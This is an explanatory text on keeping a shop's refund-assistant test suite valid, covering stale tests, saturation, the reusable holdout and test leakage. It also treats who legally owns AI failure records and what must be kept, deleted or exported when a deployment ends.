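Suppose the shop extends its return limit from 30 days to 45. The customer in the coat case asked for a refund 41 days after delivery, so the rejected promise of $120 is now correct. Because the coat test searches the current policy library, it will fail an assistant that follows the new rule and pass one that still follows the old rule.

A test that uses saved policies can go out of date without anyone noticing. If the shop starts asking customers to return damaged goods, the kettle test will still pass because it gives the assistant the old policy, but the pass will show only that the assistant can follow a rule the shop no longer uses.

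If 5% of the tests go out of date each month and nobody repairs them, the shop will have 480 tests after two years, but only about 283 will be valid. The number of valid tests cannot exceed 400, because at that point the shop loses 20 a month, as many as it adds. Reuse also stops growing at that point.

The shop can prevent much of this by recording which policy each test depends on. When a policy changes, the developer lists the affected tests and asks a reviewer for the new answers. Commey also recommends reviewing reference answers periodically, which should catch tests that nobody linked to a policy.

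### Saturation

A suite saturates when the system passes every test it could reasonably pass. The suite can then no longer show improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review company that was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem and did not detect gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built new tests that showed the progress much more clearly.

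Saturation can make a large improvement look small. If the assistant passes all 230 easy tests in the shop's suite of 240 but fails eight of the ten hard ones, it scores 96.7%. A new version that fails only four hard tests halves the failures, but its score rises to just 98.3%. Reporting the hard tests separately would show a jump from 20% to 60%. Before working on the last few failures, the developer should check that those tests are solvable, since the flawed SWE-bench tests rejected correct work.

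### Tuning to the tests

Tests also become less informative when a developer uses them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all produce correct drafts 90% of the time. On 200 tests, chance gives each version's score a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will average about 94%. The developer will probably choose the version with that score, but it will still average 90% on new cases.

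Even without cheating, a developer who reads each failed test, adjusts the prompt and reruns the suite will gradually fit the prompt to those cases. According to Commey, the symptoms are good test scores with poor results in use, and failures on reworded versions of tests that the system passes.

Improving one measure can also hurt another. When Airbnb trained a model on the replies its staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on the preferred replies that staff had also adopted gave a helpfulness score of 0.718 and a citation score of 0.137. If helpfulness had been the only test, Airbnb would have chosen the version with worse citations.

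### The reusable holdout

The usual protection against overfitting is a *holdout*, a set of cases that developers keep out of tuning and use only to check the result. But each check reveals something about the holdout, and a developer who acts on enough results will start to overfit to it as well. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a way to reuse a holdout many times while limiting this effect.

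Their method, called Thresholdout, compares a version's score on the tuning cases with its score on the holdout. If the difference is below a threshold, the developer sees only the tuning score. If it is larger, the developer sees the holdout score with a little random noise added, and the method deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. The method also adds noise to the threshold, so a developer can't work out individual holdout results by making tiny changes.

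With a threshold of three percentage points, if a version scored 94% on the tuning cases and 93% on the holdout, the reported score would usually be 94%. If the holdout score were 87% instead, the reported score would be near 87%, and the developer could tell that the tuning score was too high.

Dwork and colleagues proved that the holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions asked. It needs to grow faster, roughly with the square root, in the number of large disagreements between tuning and holdout scores. A holdout of a given size can therefore check a huge number of versions with accurate tuning scores, but far fewer with inflated ones.

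An experiment with random data illustrated the problem. Nothing in the data could predict the labels better than a coin toss, but when an analyst repeatedly used an ordinary holdout to choose variables, the resulting model seemed to predict well. With Thresholdout, the holdout correctly showed that the model did no better than chance.

The proof suits large datasets better than a refund suite of 200 cases, where the noise needed to protect the holdout could hide the differences the shop wants to measure. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the holdout, so it doesn't protect against a new returns policy.

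The shop can still use the main idea, which is to reveal as little about the holdout as possible. It could tell developers only whether a version meets the release standard, log every check, and replace the cases after a fixed number of checks. A limit of ten would be a guess, but safer than unlimited use.

### Leakage into training

A test leaks when its answer, or a close copy of it, reaches the model being tested, as in the earlier examples of training on the kettle record and pasting the approved reply into a prompt. A less obvious leak occurs when similar cases end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose a faulty batch of kettles produces ten nearly identical emails, and a developer assigns each to training or testing by coin flip. The chance that all ten end up in the same set is only 0.2%. NVIDIA's synthetic questions carry a similar risk, because the same few examples shaped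 both the training and test questions.

Commey suggests asking the model to recite a test, using cases newer than the model's training data, or rewording a test to see whether the model still passes. For the kettle, a developer could change the price from $34 to $41 throughout the order data. An assistant that still offers $34 has probably memorized the answer. These checks can expose a leak, but passing them doesn't prove there was none.

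### False alarms

A larger suite gives more false alarms. Suppose the shop has 240 tests and the assistant passes each of them 99% of the time. If nothing has changed and each test runs once, the chance that all 240 pass is:

0.99^240 ≈ 9%

The other 91% of runs contain at least one failure, and the average run has 2.4. With 480 tests, fewer than 1% of runs would be clean. A rule that blocks any release with a failed test would therefore block most harmless changes, and developers would probably learn to ignore it.

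One remedy is to rerun each failed test twice and raise an alarm only if it fails at least once more. The chance of any false alarm among the 240 tests then falls from 91% to about 5%. But this makes partial regressions harder to catch. If a fault lowers one test's pass rate from 99% to 70%, the rerun rule has a 15% chance of catching it, compared with 30% for a single run. The shop should run the most serious cases, such as the coat refund, many times on every change and compare their pass rates with earlier ones.

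These calculations assume that tests fail independently. Anthropic warns that several trials can fail together because of a shared problem, such as a test computer that runs out of memory. Ten failures at once may have a single cause unrelated to the assistant, so the developer should check for one before diagnosing ten separate faults.

### Splitting, refreshing and retiring cases

The shop needs a set of cases that developers can read and tune against, and a separate release set that is hidden from them. All emails from one incident, and any variants written from them, should go into the same set. The newest cases are a good choice for the release set because no earlier prompt or training run could have used them.

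The release set also has to be large enough to support the decision. Commey suggests 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference. That is about right when scores are high, since distinguishing 90% from 95% takes about 430 cases per version, but distinguishing 80% from 85% takes about 900. Both figures assume a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference.

Refreshing a set makes scores from different months hard to compare. If the old version of the assistant scored 92% in spring and the new one scores 90% on different cases in summer, the summer cases may just be harder. The shop should run both versions on the new set. It should also score both versions with the new grader whenever it changes graders, since a stricter grader can lower the score of an assistant that hasn't changed.

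Current tools automate parts of this routine. Microsoft describes a workflow for Foundry, its platform for building AI agents, using a refund agent as the example. Software samples recent traces, and people confirm what the right outcome was. An optimiser then revises the agent's instructions. A separate release suite, which the optimiser cannot access, is used to decide whether the new version proceeds to a trial with a few real users. Microsoft recommends keeping cases from one incident together and regularly adding new cases to both the training and release sets. Microsoft explains how to set up the workflow but gives no evidence of how well it works.

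Retirement should depend on what has happened to a case, because age alone doesn't make it useless.

| What has happened | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The policy has changed | Have a reviewer set the new answer, and keep the old version with its dates |
| The shop no longer does this kind of work | Stop running the test, and archive it |
| The assistant passes reliably | Move the test from the capability tests to the regression suite |
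| A developer has read a case in the release set to repair a fault | Move it to the tuning set, and replace it with a fresh case |
| The answer has leaked into training or a prompt | Stop using the case to compare versions |
| Results vary although nothing has changed | Check the grader and the test environment, then run more trials |
| Several tests cover the same rule | Keep the few with the most different wording |

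Saving money on runs is rarely a good reason to retire a test. At ten trials a month and three cents a trial, a test costs $3.60 a year. Fifteen minutes of a developer's time spent on one false alarm usually costs more than that, so unreliable tests and tests with wrong expected answers deserve attention first.

At Anthropic, evaluation work went best when a dedicated team maintained the shared testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tests. The shop is too small for that, but it can make one person responsible for reviewing the suite whenever a policy changes. That person should archive retired tests instead of deleting them, since an old rule can come back into force. The shop may bring back its holiday returns policy next winter, for example, and would then need the tests that depend on it.

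## Who owns the cases, the diagnoses and the tests

The shop can archive its holiday tests only if it has the right to keep them. Suppose the developer who diagnosed the failures and wrote the tests works for a supplier. This small company built the assistant on a commercial language model and runs it for the shop and 39 other retailers. It keeps the traces and tests on the servers of a third company, which sells testing software. If the shop and the supplier part on bad terms, each can plausibly claim to own the coat case.

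Business contracts use "customer" for the company that pays for the software, so we'll call the people who buy kettles and coats shoppers.

### Seven layers

Different people made different parts of the coat case, so it helps to divide the collection into layers before asking who owns it.

| Layer | In the coat case | Who may have a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The email, the order data and the returns policy | The shopper, who wrote the email and whom the order describes; the shop, which wrote the policy and holds the order |
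| Outputs | The draft promising $120 | The shop or the supplier, depending on their contract and on who holds the account with the model's developer |
| Review decisions | "Too late, 30-day limit", and the reply that staff wrote instead | The shop, as the reviewers' employer; the reviewers, whose performance the records reveal |
| Diagnoses | The policy had expired, and the search ignores expiry dates | The supplier, whose developer worked this out; the shop, whose confidential records they used |
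| Failure taxonomy | "Search returns expired documents" | The supplier; less plausibly, every client whose failures shaped the list |
| Test code | A script that runs the search live | The supplier, which wrote it; the shop, if it paid for the script; the testing-tool vendor, for any of its own software inside |
| Graders | A prompt asking whether the draft promises cash | The same parties, plus the developer of the model that does the grading, whose terms restrict how others use the verdicts |

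### What it means to own data

People who say they own data usually have some mixture of copyright, database right, trade secret protection, contractual promises and physical control. Different parties can hold these rights and controls over the same refund record, and no single law makes any of them its owner.

*Copyright* protects original expression. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, so the unedited coat draft probably has no copyright in the United States. Copyright can cover a person's edits, but deleting one apology from the kettle reply almost certainly isn't enough. The shop has a better claim to the reply its staff wrote after rejecting the coat draft, though a court might find that reply too short and routine to protect. If a freelancer wrote that reply, the freelancer normally keeps the copyright unless they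 sign it over.

The supplier's copyright in its test code is much stronger. But copyright doesn't cover ideas, so anyone who learns that the search ignores expiry dates can describe the fault in their own words, unless a duty of confidence stops them.

*Database right* exists in the EU but not in the United States. For 15 years, it lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. In British Horseracing Board v William Hill (2004), the EU's highest court refused to count money spent on creating the data. The shop creates refund records by answering emails, so the cost of that work may not count, though the later cost of confirming approvals and organising the cases might. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk, so a supplier that pays for the corpus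 could hold the right even if the corpus consists largely of the shop's records.

American law gives less weight to effort. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the work of compiling a telephone directory did not entitle it to copyright. A collection qualifies only if a person selected or arranged its contents with some originality. A carefully chosen suite of 200 cases might meet that standard, but a log of every draft would not.

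*Trade secrecy* suits a failure corpus better. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A list of the assistant's weaknesses would be useful to a rival and to a dishonest shopper seeking a refund under an expired policy. But the law doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same faults independently, and the shop may lose protection if it shares the cases without a confidentiality agreement.

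A *contract* can settle most of what these laws leave open, but it binds only the parties that agree to it, so the shop and the supplier can't sign away a shopper's rights under data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that decides to use the emails for its own purposes becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own lawful basis, even if the shop has given permission.

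*Physical control* determines what each party can do in practice. Under older terms for Claude models sold through Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic received usage volumes and alerts about harmful content but not the customer's inputs and outputs, so it could hardly misuse them. If the shop legally owns every test but can see the tests only through the supplier's website, it still depends on the supplier for access.

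### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The supplier's rights depend partly on its contract with the model's developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025 and were still current in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents. OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026.

The OpenAI clauses below come from the previous version, which took effect on 31 May 2025, according to the forum notice *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025). The ownership clause is the same in the current version. The clauses on feedback and competing models also appear in OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers, which has an approval date of 30 April 2026.

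| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the outputs? | The customer. OpenAI transfers any rights it has | The customer. Anthropic transfers any rights it has, if the customer complies with the terms |
| What counts as feedback? | Any feedback about the services that the customer gives OpenAI, which can use it without restriction or payment | Anthropic doesn't define it, but can use it without obligation to the customer |
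| Can the developer train on inputs and outputs? | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | No, though Anthropic treats some feedback as permission |
| Can the customer build competing models? | Not with OpenAI's outputs, with two exceptions | Not by using Anthropic's services, unless Anthropic approves |

Each company settles ownership only between itself and its customer. Here the customer is the supplier, because it holds the account. The shop owns the drafts only if its contract with the supplier passes those rights on.

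Each company also transfers only the rights it has, "if any", so if the coat draft has no copyright, the transfer can't create one. OpenAI adds that other users may receive similar outputs, which don't belong to the first customer. So the shop can't use this clause to stop a rival's assistant from offering refunds in the same words.

OpenAI and Anthropic also require the account holder to guarantee that it has the right to submit the inputs. A test resubmits its input on every run, so a supplier that used the shop's coat email to test another retailer's assistant would renew that guarantee each time. The supplier would need permission to use the email for testing other clients' assistants as well as for answering it.

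### When a review becomes feedback

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their promises about training. OpenAI's *Business Terms* ruled out using customers' content to improve its services, but its later agreement allows this with the customer's explicit consent. Anthropic ruled out training on content from "paid Services" in January 2024, and its current terms broaden that promise by dropping the word "paid".

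The feedback clauses matter more for a failure corpus, because a rejection with a reason is feedback in the ordinary sense. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic's help page for business customers, when someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in its products, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user and the customer, and may train models on it. It doesn't take the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, but it keeps anything copied from them into the conversation. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn off the feedback buttons.

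One click can therefore let Anthropic train on a conversation that it otherwise couldn't. If the shop's staff reviewed drafts in Claude's own app, clicking thumbs-down on the coat draft would send Anthropic the shopper's email and any order details that staff had pasted in. Clicking "reject" in the supplier's software sends Anthropic nothing unless the supplier forwards the rejection. Staff may not notice the difference, so the shop should decide which button they use.

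Under OpenAI's agreement, the company can use feedback without restriction, but it needs explicit consent to use customers' inputs and outputs to improve its services. If the supplier reports the coat failure and attaches the trace, the complaint is clearly feedback, but the attached email and draft are still the customer's content. OpenAI could argue that sending them was consent, and the agreement leaves that question open. The supplier can avoid the dispute by reproducing the fault with an invented shopper and sending that version.

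### Limits on competing models

The restriction on competing models affects some uses of the collection more than others. Under OpenAI's exceptions, customers can use outputs to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. They can also fine-tune models that OpenAI provides.

| Use of the shop's collection | Under OpenAI's agreement |
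|---|---|
| Run the coat test on several companies' models to choose one | Probably allowed, because choosing a model isn't developing one |
| Train a private model to flag risky drafts | Allowed by the first exception |
| Sell that flagging model to the other 39 retailers | The exception no longer applies, so the answer depends on whether the model competes with OpenAI's products |
| Fine-tune an OpenAI model on approved drafts | Allowed by the second exception |
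| Train another company's model on approved drafts | Neither exception applies, so again the answer depends on whether it competes |

Anthropic's terms don't contain these two exceptions. They ban customers from using its services to build a competing product, such as by training competing models. A supplier that wants to train a refund model on drafts written by Claude should ask Anthropic first. Neither company defines competition precisely enough to tell whether a small model that only answers refund emails would count as competing.

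Replies that staff wrote from scratch aren't outputs, so OpenAI's restriction on outputs doesn't apply to them. A model grader's verdicts are outputs, even when the grader is judging another company's model. The collection should therefore record who or what produced each reply and verdict, because the supplier will need to know this before training anything on them.

### The testing-tool vendor

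The company that hosts the tests holds copies of nearly everything. The supplier's agreement with the model's developer doesn't restrict that company, so it needs its own contract.

OpenAI has offered evaluation tools as well as models, and its Services Agreement covers the tools it provides to businesses. A case that the supplier uploads to such a tool is an input, and a model grader's verdict is an output, so as between the supplier and OpenAI, the supplier owns both. The agreement's training, feedback and competition clauses apply in the same way.

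When the vendor is independent, the supplier has to check the same four points, and also whether the vendor sends cases to another company's model for grading. If it does, the supplier needs to know whose account the vendor uses, because the model's developer makes its promises to the account holder.

The documents that accompany a contract can also change who owns what. OpenAI's *Service Terms*, which set rules for particular products, override the main agreement where the two conflict. Under the Services Agreement, an order form takes priority over both. A large buyer can negotiate better terms in the order form, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard text.

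### Rules for public buyers

Governments have more bargaining power and have used it to restrict training on their data. In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to address data ownership and intellectual property in their AI contracts. The contracts must permanently bar suppliers from using non-public agency inputs and the resulting outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents.

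OpenAI's federal agreement is stricter than its ordinary one in a similar way. It bars OpenAI from using the agency's content to train models or "otherwise for commercial advantage" without explicit agreement, except for work done solely for that agency, such as fine-tuning. Anthropic's undated *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal buyers keep the ordinary ban on training.

Both federal versions still let the companies use feedback but limit mentions of it in advertising. Anthropic's help page lists Claude Gov, its government product, among the products it covers. One employee's thumbs-down probably isn't an agency's explicit consent, so agencies should switch off any such button or state in the contract that a click isn't consent.

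In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the US government's purchasing, published for comment a draft clause that would go further. It would give the government ownership of its inputs and outputs and of custom work done for it, and would bar contractors from using government data to improve AI for anyone else. If a federal agency ran the refund assistant, it might then own the coat test as custom work, as well as the email inside it. The draft doesn't bind contractors unless the GSA adopts it or writes it into a contract.

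The EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, are voluntary terms that public bodies can add to their contracts. They treat data sets as separate property from the AI system. The public body keeps the rights to data sets that it supplies or that the parties create under the contract, including versions that the supplier has labelled or cleaned. The supplier can't use them for other purposes unless the parties agree. The supplier keeps the rights to data sets that it brings, and the public body gets a right to use them.

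This approach would probably give a public buyer the coat case and its diagnosis, since a diagnosis is a kind of label. The supplier would keep the diagnostic method. Private companies could copy this distinction, which is clearer than promising that the customer owns "its data".

### The shop's argument and the supplier's

The shop can argue that the corpus exists only because of its business. Its shoppers wrote the emails, its managers wrote the policies, and its staff recognised the coat draft as wrong. It also bears the consequences when a bad draft goes out. If the supplier can reuse everything, the shop's reviewers will be helping to improve the assistants of 39 other retailers, some of them competitors.

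The supplier can argue that its work turned the rejected drafts into a failure corpus. The reviewer wrote only "Too late, 30-day limit". The supplier's developer read the trace, found the expired policy, tested the repair and wrote the variants. If the shop could take all of this to a competing supplier, the competitor would get that work for free, and the original supplier would have less reason to diagnose failures thoroughly. This is plausible, but none of these contracts shows how much it affects the quality of diagnosis.

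Comparing hours of work doesn't settle the argument, because effort alone doesn't create a right in American copyright law. The comparison also depends on the assumptions behind it. If staff spend one minute reading each of 10,000 drafts a month, they work about 167 hours. If the supplier spends 15 minutes diagnosing each of the 600 genuine failures that the more careful staff catch, it works 150 hours. Different assumptions could easily make the supplier's total larger.

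The supplier's better argument is that it can use what it learns from one client to protect the others. Suppose all 40 retailers use the same search software and keep an expired policy in their libraries. By the earlier estimates, a retailer that has to discover the fault itself will lose an average of $80 before the first catch if its reviewers are careful, and $480 if they are less careful. Repairing the search everywhere after the first discovery would save the other 39 retailers between $3,120 and $18,720 in total. The shop benefits too, because some faults will turn up at other retailers first.

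But to do this, the supplier only needs to know that its search ignores expired dates and have a test for that fault. The test can use an invented shopper and an invented policy, so the supplier doesn't need to own the coat case. The argument is strong for sharing diagnoses but weak for sharing emails, approved replies or the shop's failure rate.

It is also weaker for some diagnoses than for others. Three of the causes that could have produced the same $120 promise show why:

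- If the search ignores expiry dates, the fault is in software that all 40 retailers use, so they should all get the repair.
- If the assistant looks up the wrong coat order, the fault is probably in shared software too, though the supplier should confirm that with invented orders.
- If the shop's policy doesn't make clear whether a coat counts as "seasonal goods", only the shop needs to know.

### Three contracts tried on the coat case

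Under shop ownership with a licence back, the shop owns the cases, diagnoses and tests, and licenses some of them to the supplier. A licence "to improve our services" is too broad, because it could let the supplier train a refund model on the shop's approved replies and sell that model to a rival. Removing the effect of those replies from a trained model would be much harder than deleting a test.

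A better licence would list the permitted uses. The supplier could use diagnoses and altered cases to test and repair its software for any client. It could not train models on them, show them to other clients or pass them to anyone else except companies that host the tests. The 24 coat variants would suit this licence well, since their details already differ from the original.

If the licence ended when the shop left, the supplier would have to delete its coat variants, and the old fault could return for the other 39 retailers without any test to catch it. A permanent licence would be reasonable for altered cases that identify neither the shop nor a shopper, but hard to justify for the original email.

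The shop can license to the supplier only the rights it holds. The licence doesn't remove OpenAI's restrictions on outputs or the need for a lawful basis for using shoppers' personal data.

*A shared taxonomy without cases.* The supplier adds "search returns expired documents" to a list that all its clients can use, and the shop keeps the coat case. This protects shoppers' privacy and requires little from the shop. But a label leaves out the conditions that produced the failure, so the supplier should add an invented example and a test to each one.

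Even a fault's label might identify a client, for example if only one client offers the employee gift cards that the assistant mishandles. Counts are more sensitive still, since the shop may not want rivals to know that expired policies caused 18 of its 39 confirmed failures. The supplier would do better to repair shared software immediately and let the first client check the published description than to wait until three clients had the same fault before listing it, because two more clients would then suffer before anyone received a warning.

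Under *joint control*, the shop and the supplier both own the collection, and neither can change or reuse it alone. This can produce deadlock, for example if the supplier wants to use the coat case for another client and the shop refuses.

The default legal rules on joint ownership also differ by country. In the United States, each co-owner of a copyright can usually use the work and license it non-exclusively without the other's consent, but must share the licensing profits. In the United Kingdom, a co-owner generally needs that consent. If a contract makes a test script "jointly owned" without further terms, the supplier could therefore be free to license it to other retailers in the United States but need the co-owner's consent to do so in the United Kingdom.

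Joint control makes more sense for the hidden release set. A supplier with sole control can retire a test that its new version keeps failing, and a shop with sole control can change the standard after the supplier has finished the work. Requiring both to approve changes prevents this. Someone still has to settle disagreements, which an outside reviewer could do without owning any part of the set.

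No single arrangement suits every layer. For the refund assistant, a sensible contract would combine them.

| Layer | Who should own or control it | What the other party should get |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and review decisions | The shop, subject to shoppers' and reviewers' rights | The supplier can use them to run, test and repair the shop's assistant |
| Diagnoses | The shop | The supplier can reuse lessons about shared software, without the shop's details |
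| Failure taxonomy | The supplier | The shop can keep using the categories that describe its own cases |
| Tests and graders for the shop's rules | The shop | The supplier can keep altered versions that test shared software |
| General test code and graders | The supplier | The shop can run them, or get an equivalent in a common format |
| Release set | Both, with an agreed way to settle disputes | The supplier's developers don't see the cases |

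The supplier may charge more for these terms, and the shop may decide that its policies and replies aren't secret enough to justify the price. It could then reasonably give the supplier broader reuse rights in return for a lower price, as long as those rights exclude shoppers' data. A shop that can't negotiate can still save its own copy of every email, draft and review decision from the first day, if the supplier's standard terms and data protection law allow it.

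## What is kept, deleted and handed over when a deployment ends

When the assistant stops running, the supplier, the testing-tool vendor and the model's developer may all have copies of the coat email, in addition to any the shop has saved. The law may require one of them to delete a record that another has to keep.

### Four ways a deployment can end

When the contract expires and nothing replaces the assistant, the supplier still holds most of the traces and tests. The main danger is neglect. Old emails can stay on a server for years, or the supplier can close the account before the shop has copied its tests.

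When the shop changes supplier, it needs the collection to check whether the new supplier's assistant repeats the old mistakes, but the old supplier has little reason to help a competitor by handing it over.

When the *developer retires the model*, the shop and the supplier keep their records but can no longer run the old version. They should run the whole suite on it several times before the shutdown and save the outputs, which will be their only baseline for judging the replacement. If a grader uses the retired model, they also have to choose a new model for it and test the grader on answers whose quality they already know.

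When the *shop withdraws the assistant after harm*, the records become evidence. Suppose a member of staff sent a shopper a draft by the assistant that contained another shopper's address. The shop, the supplier and the vendor should all stop routinely deleting records, and the supplier should save the faulty version of the assistant before anyone repairs it.

### Duties to delete

The GDPR distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the shop is the controller and the supplier is its processor. The storage limitation rule lets the shop keep data that identify a shopper only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the shop has to choose one and justify it. Testing is a reasonable purpose for keeping a few hundred selected cases, but a weak justification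 for keeping 120,000 emails a year.

A shopper can also ask the shop to erase their data, and the shop normally has a month to respond. It can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or that the law requires it to keep. If it agrees and the shopper's email is also a test case, it has to delete the email from both the order system and the test suite. It can find the test copy only if each test records where it came from.

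When a service ends, Article 28(3)(g) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires the processor to delete or return all the personal data, whichever the controller chooses, and to delete existing copies unless EU or national law requires it to store them. The supplier therefore can't keep the coat email just because it makes a good test, but it can keep the lesson that its search ignores expiry dates, because that isn't personal data.

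A contract can extend the deletion duty further. A sample clause on Law Insider, a library of contract wording, covers "test and reject material" and requires written confirmation of the deletion and its date. The clause doesn't define that phrase, which could include a failure corpus. A supplier that signs such a clause should check whether it covers diagnoses as well as the emails behind them.

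HIPAA, the US law on health information, is slightly more flexible. Under HIPAA, a *business associate* is a company that handles patients' information for a hospital or insurer. Its contract must require it to return or destroy that information when the contract ends, if feasible, and keep no copies. If this isn't feasible, perhaps because the company can't delete individual records from a backup, the contract's protections continue. The company can then use the information only for the purposes that prevented its return or destruction, which wouldn't include testing another hospital's assistant.

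The model's developer may hold copies for longer than the supplier does. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives 30 days as the normal limit for keeping inputs and outputs in the logs of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI keeps no such logs for customers with a zero-retention agreement. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic plans to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models to detect attacks spread over several requests. If the supplier runs the coat test on such a model for the last time on 30 June, it should wait until at least 30 July to confirm that every copy has gone.

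### Duties to keep

The EU AI Act requires records mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. An assistant that drafts refund emails isn't classed as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports, for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

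A test report can therefore outlast the logs needed to explain it by more than nine years. Someone investigating an old failure might learn that the test failed but not why. A provider can reduce this problem by including its diagnoses, with personal data removed, in the technical documentation.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The post-market monitoring rules are in a different chapter of the Act, but they also cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

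Once the rules on serious incidents apply, a provider will usually have 15 days to report one. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, so developers will have to preserve the faulty system before fixing it.

Makers of medical devices have kept failure records for decades. In the United States, a complaint is any written, electronic or spoken claim that a device on the market is deficient. The manufacturer reviews each complaint and decides whether to investigate. It records what it found and corrected, or, if it didn't investigate, why not and who made that decision. Manufacturers generally keep these files for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after releasing it.

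This is much more informative than a "reject" click, and the shop could adopt part of it with little effort. When a developer decides not to diagnose a rejected draft, they could record a short reason to separate mistaken rejections from failures nobody had time to examine.

A legal dispute can override normal deletion schedules. A *litigation hold* is an instruction to preserve records that may be relevant to the dispute. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve records begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be before anyone files one. A court can penalise a party that loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and the penalties are most severe for deliberate destruction. A supplier might be tempted to delete its failure corpus, because the corpus could show that the supplier knew about a fault and left it in place. The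 supplier can usually defend deleting old cases on a regular schedule, but not deleting them after an injured shopper complains.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that many privacy laws give users a right to deletion.

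On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested deletion or privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). She noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would preserve such logs without an order. In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to its users. Wang declined to reconsider, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that a district judge rejected OpenAI's objections in June.

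According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. If the shop's supplier had used the API without such an agreement that summer, OpenAI would have kept the drafts even after the shop and the supplier had deleted all their copies.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had listed.

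OpenAI let only a small legal and security team use the preserved logs, and only for legal purposes, so they weren't available for testing. The shop should treat its own records under a legal hold the same way. It can keep the original coat record untouched for a court while developers work with a synthetic version.

A customer can limit its exposure in advance with a zero-retention agreement. Such an agreement would have kept the shop's emails out of the order, because OpenAI would have had no logs of them to preserve. But the developer then can't help to recover a lost trace, so the shop or its supplier has to record everything it will need.

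### What a departing customer can export

The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of *data processing services* (broadly, cloud services) the right to take their data to another provider. The Act defines *exportable data* as the inputs, outputs and metadata that the customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate. The definition excludes data protected by the intellectual property or trade secrets of the provider or anyone else.

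If the Act covers the shop's assistant, the shop can probably export its emails, drafts and review decisions. The Act's definition of the data covered when a customer switches providers explicitly includes output data. In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, the lawyer Ian Gauci writes that the Act gives no access to model outputs "as such", but he relies on a passage about data from connected products.

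The contract must allow for three periods. The notice period lasts at most two months. A transition of at most 30 days follows, during which the provider keeps the service running and gives reasonable help. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. If the shop gives notice on 1 March 2027 and the first two periods last as long as normally allowed, the transition runs from 1 May to 31 May, and the shop can retrieve data until at least 30 June. The customer can extend the transition once. The provider can extend it to up to seven months, but only if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible.

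Once the switch has succeeded and the retrieval period has ended, the provider has to erase the exportable data that the customer directly generated or that directly relates to the customer. This duty covers more than personal data, so the supplier might also have to erase the shop's return policies. From 12 January 2027 the provider can't charge for the switch, though it can still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

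A provider can withhold data about the internal functioning of its service if exporting them could reveal its trade secrets. However, the exemption can't impede or delay the switch, and the contract has to list every exempt category, so the supplier shouldn't be able to wait until the shop leaves and then declare the whole failure corpus secret.

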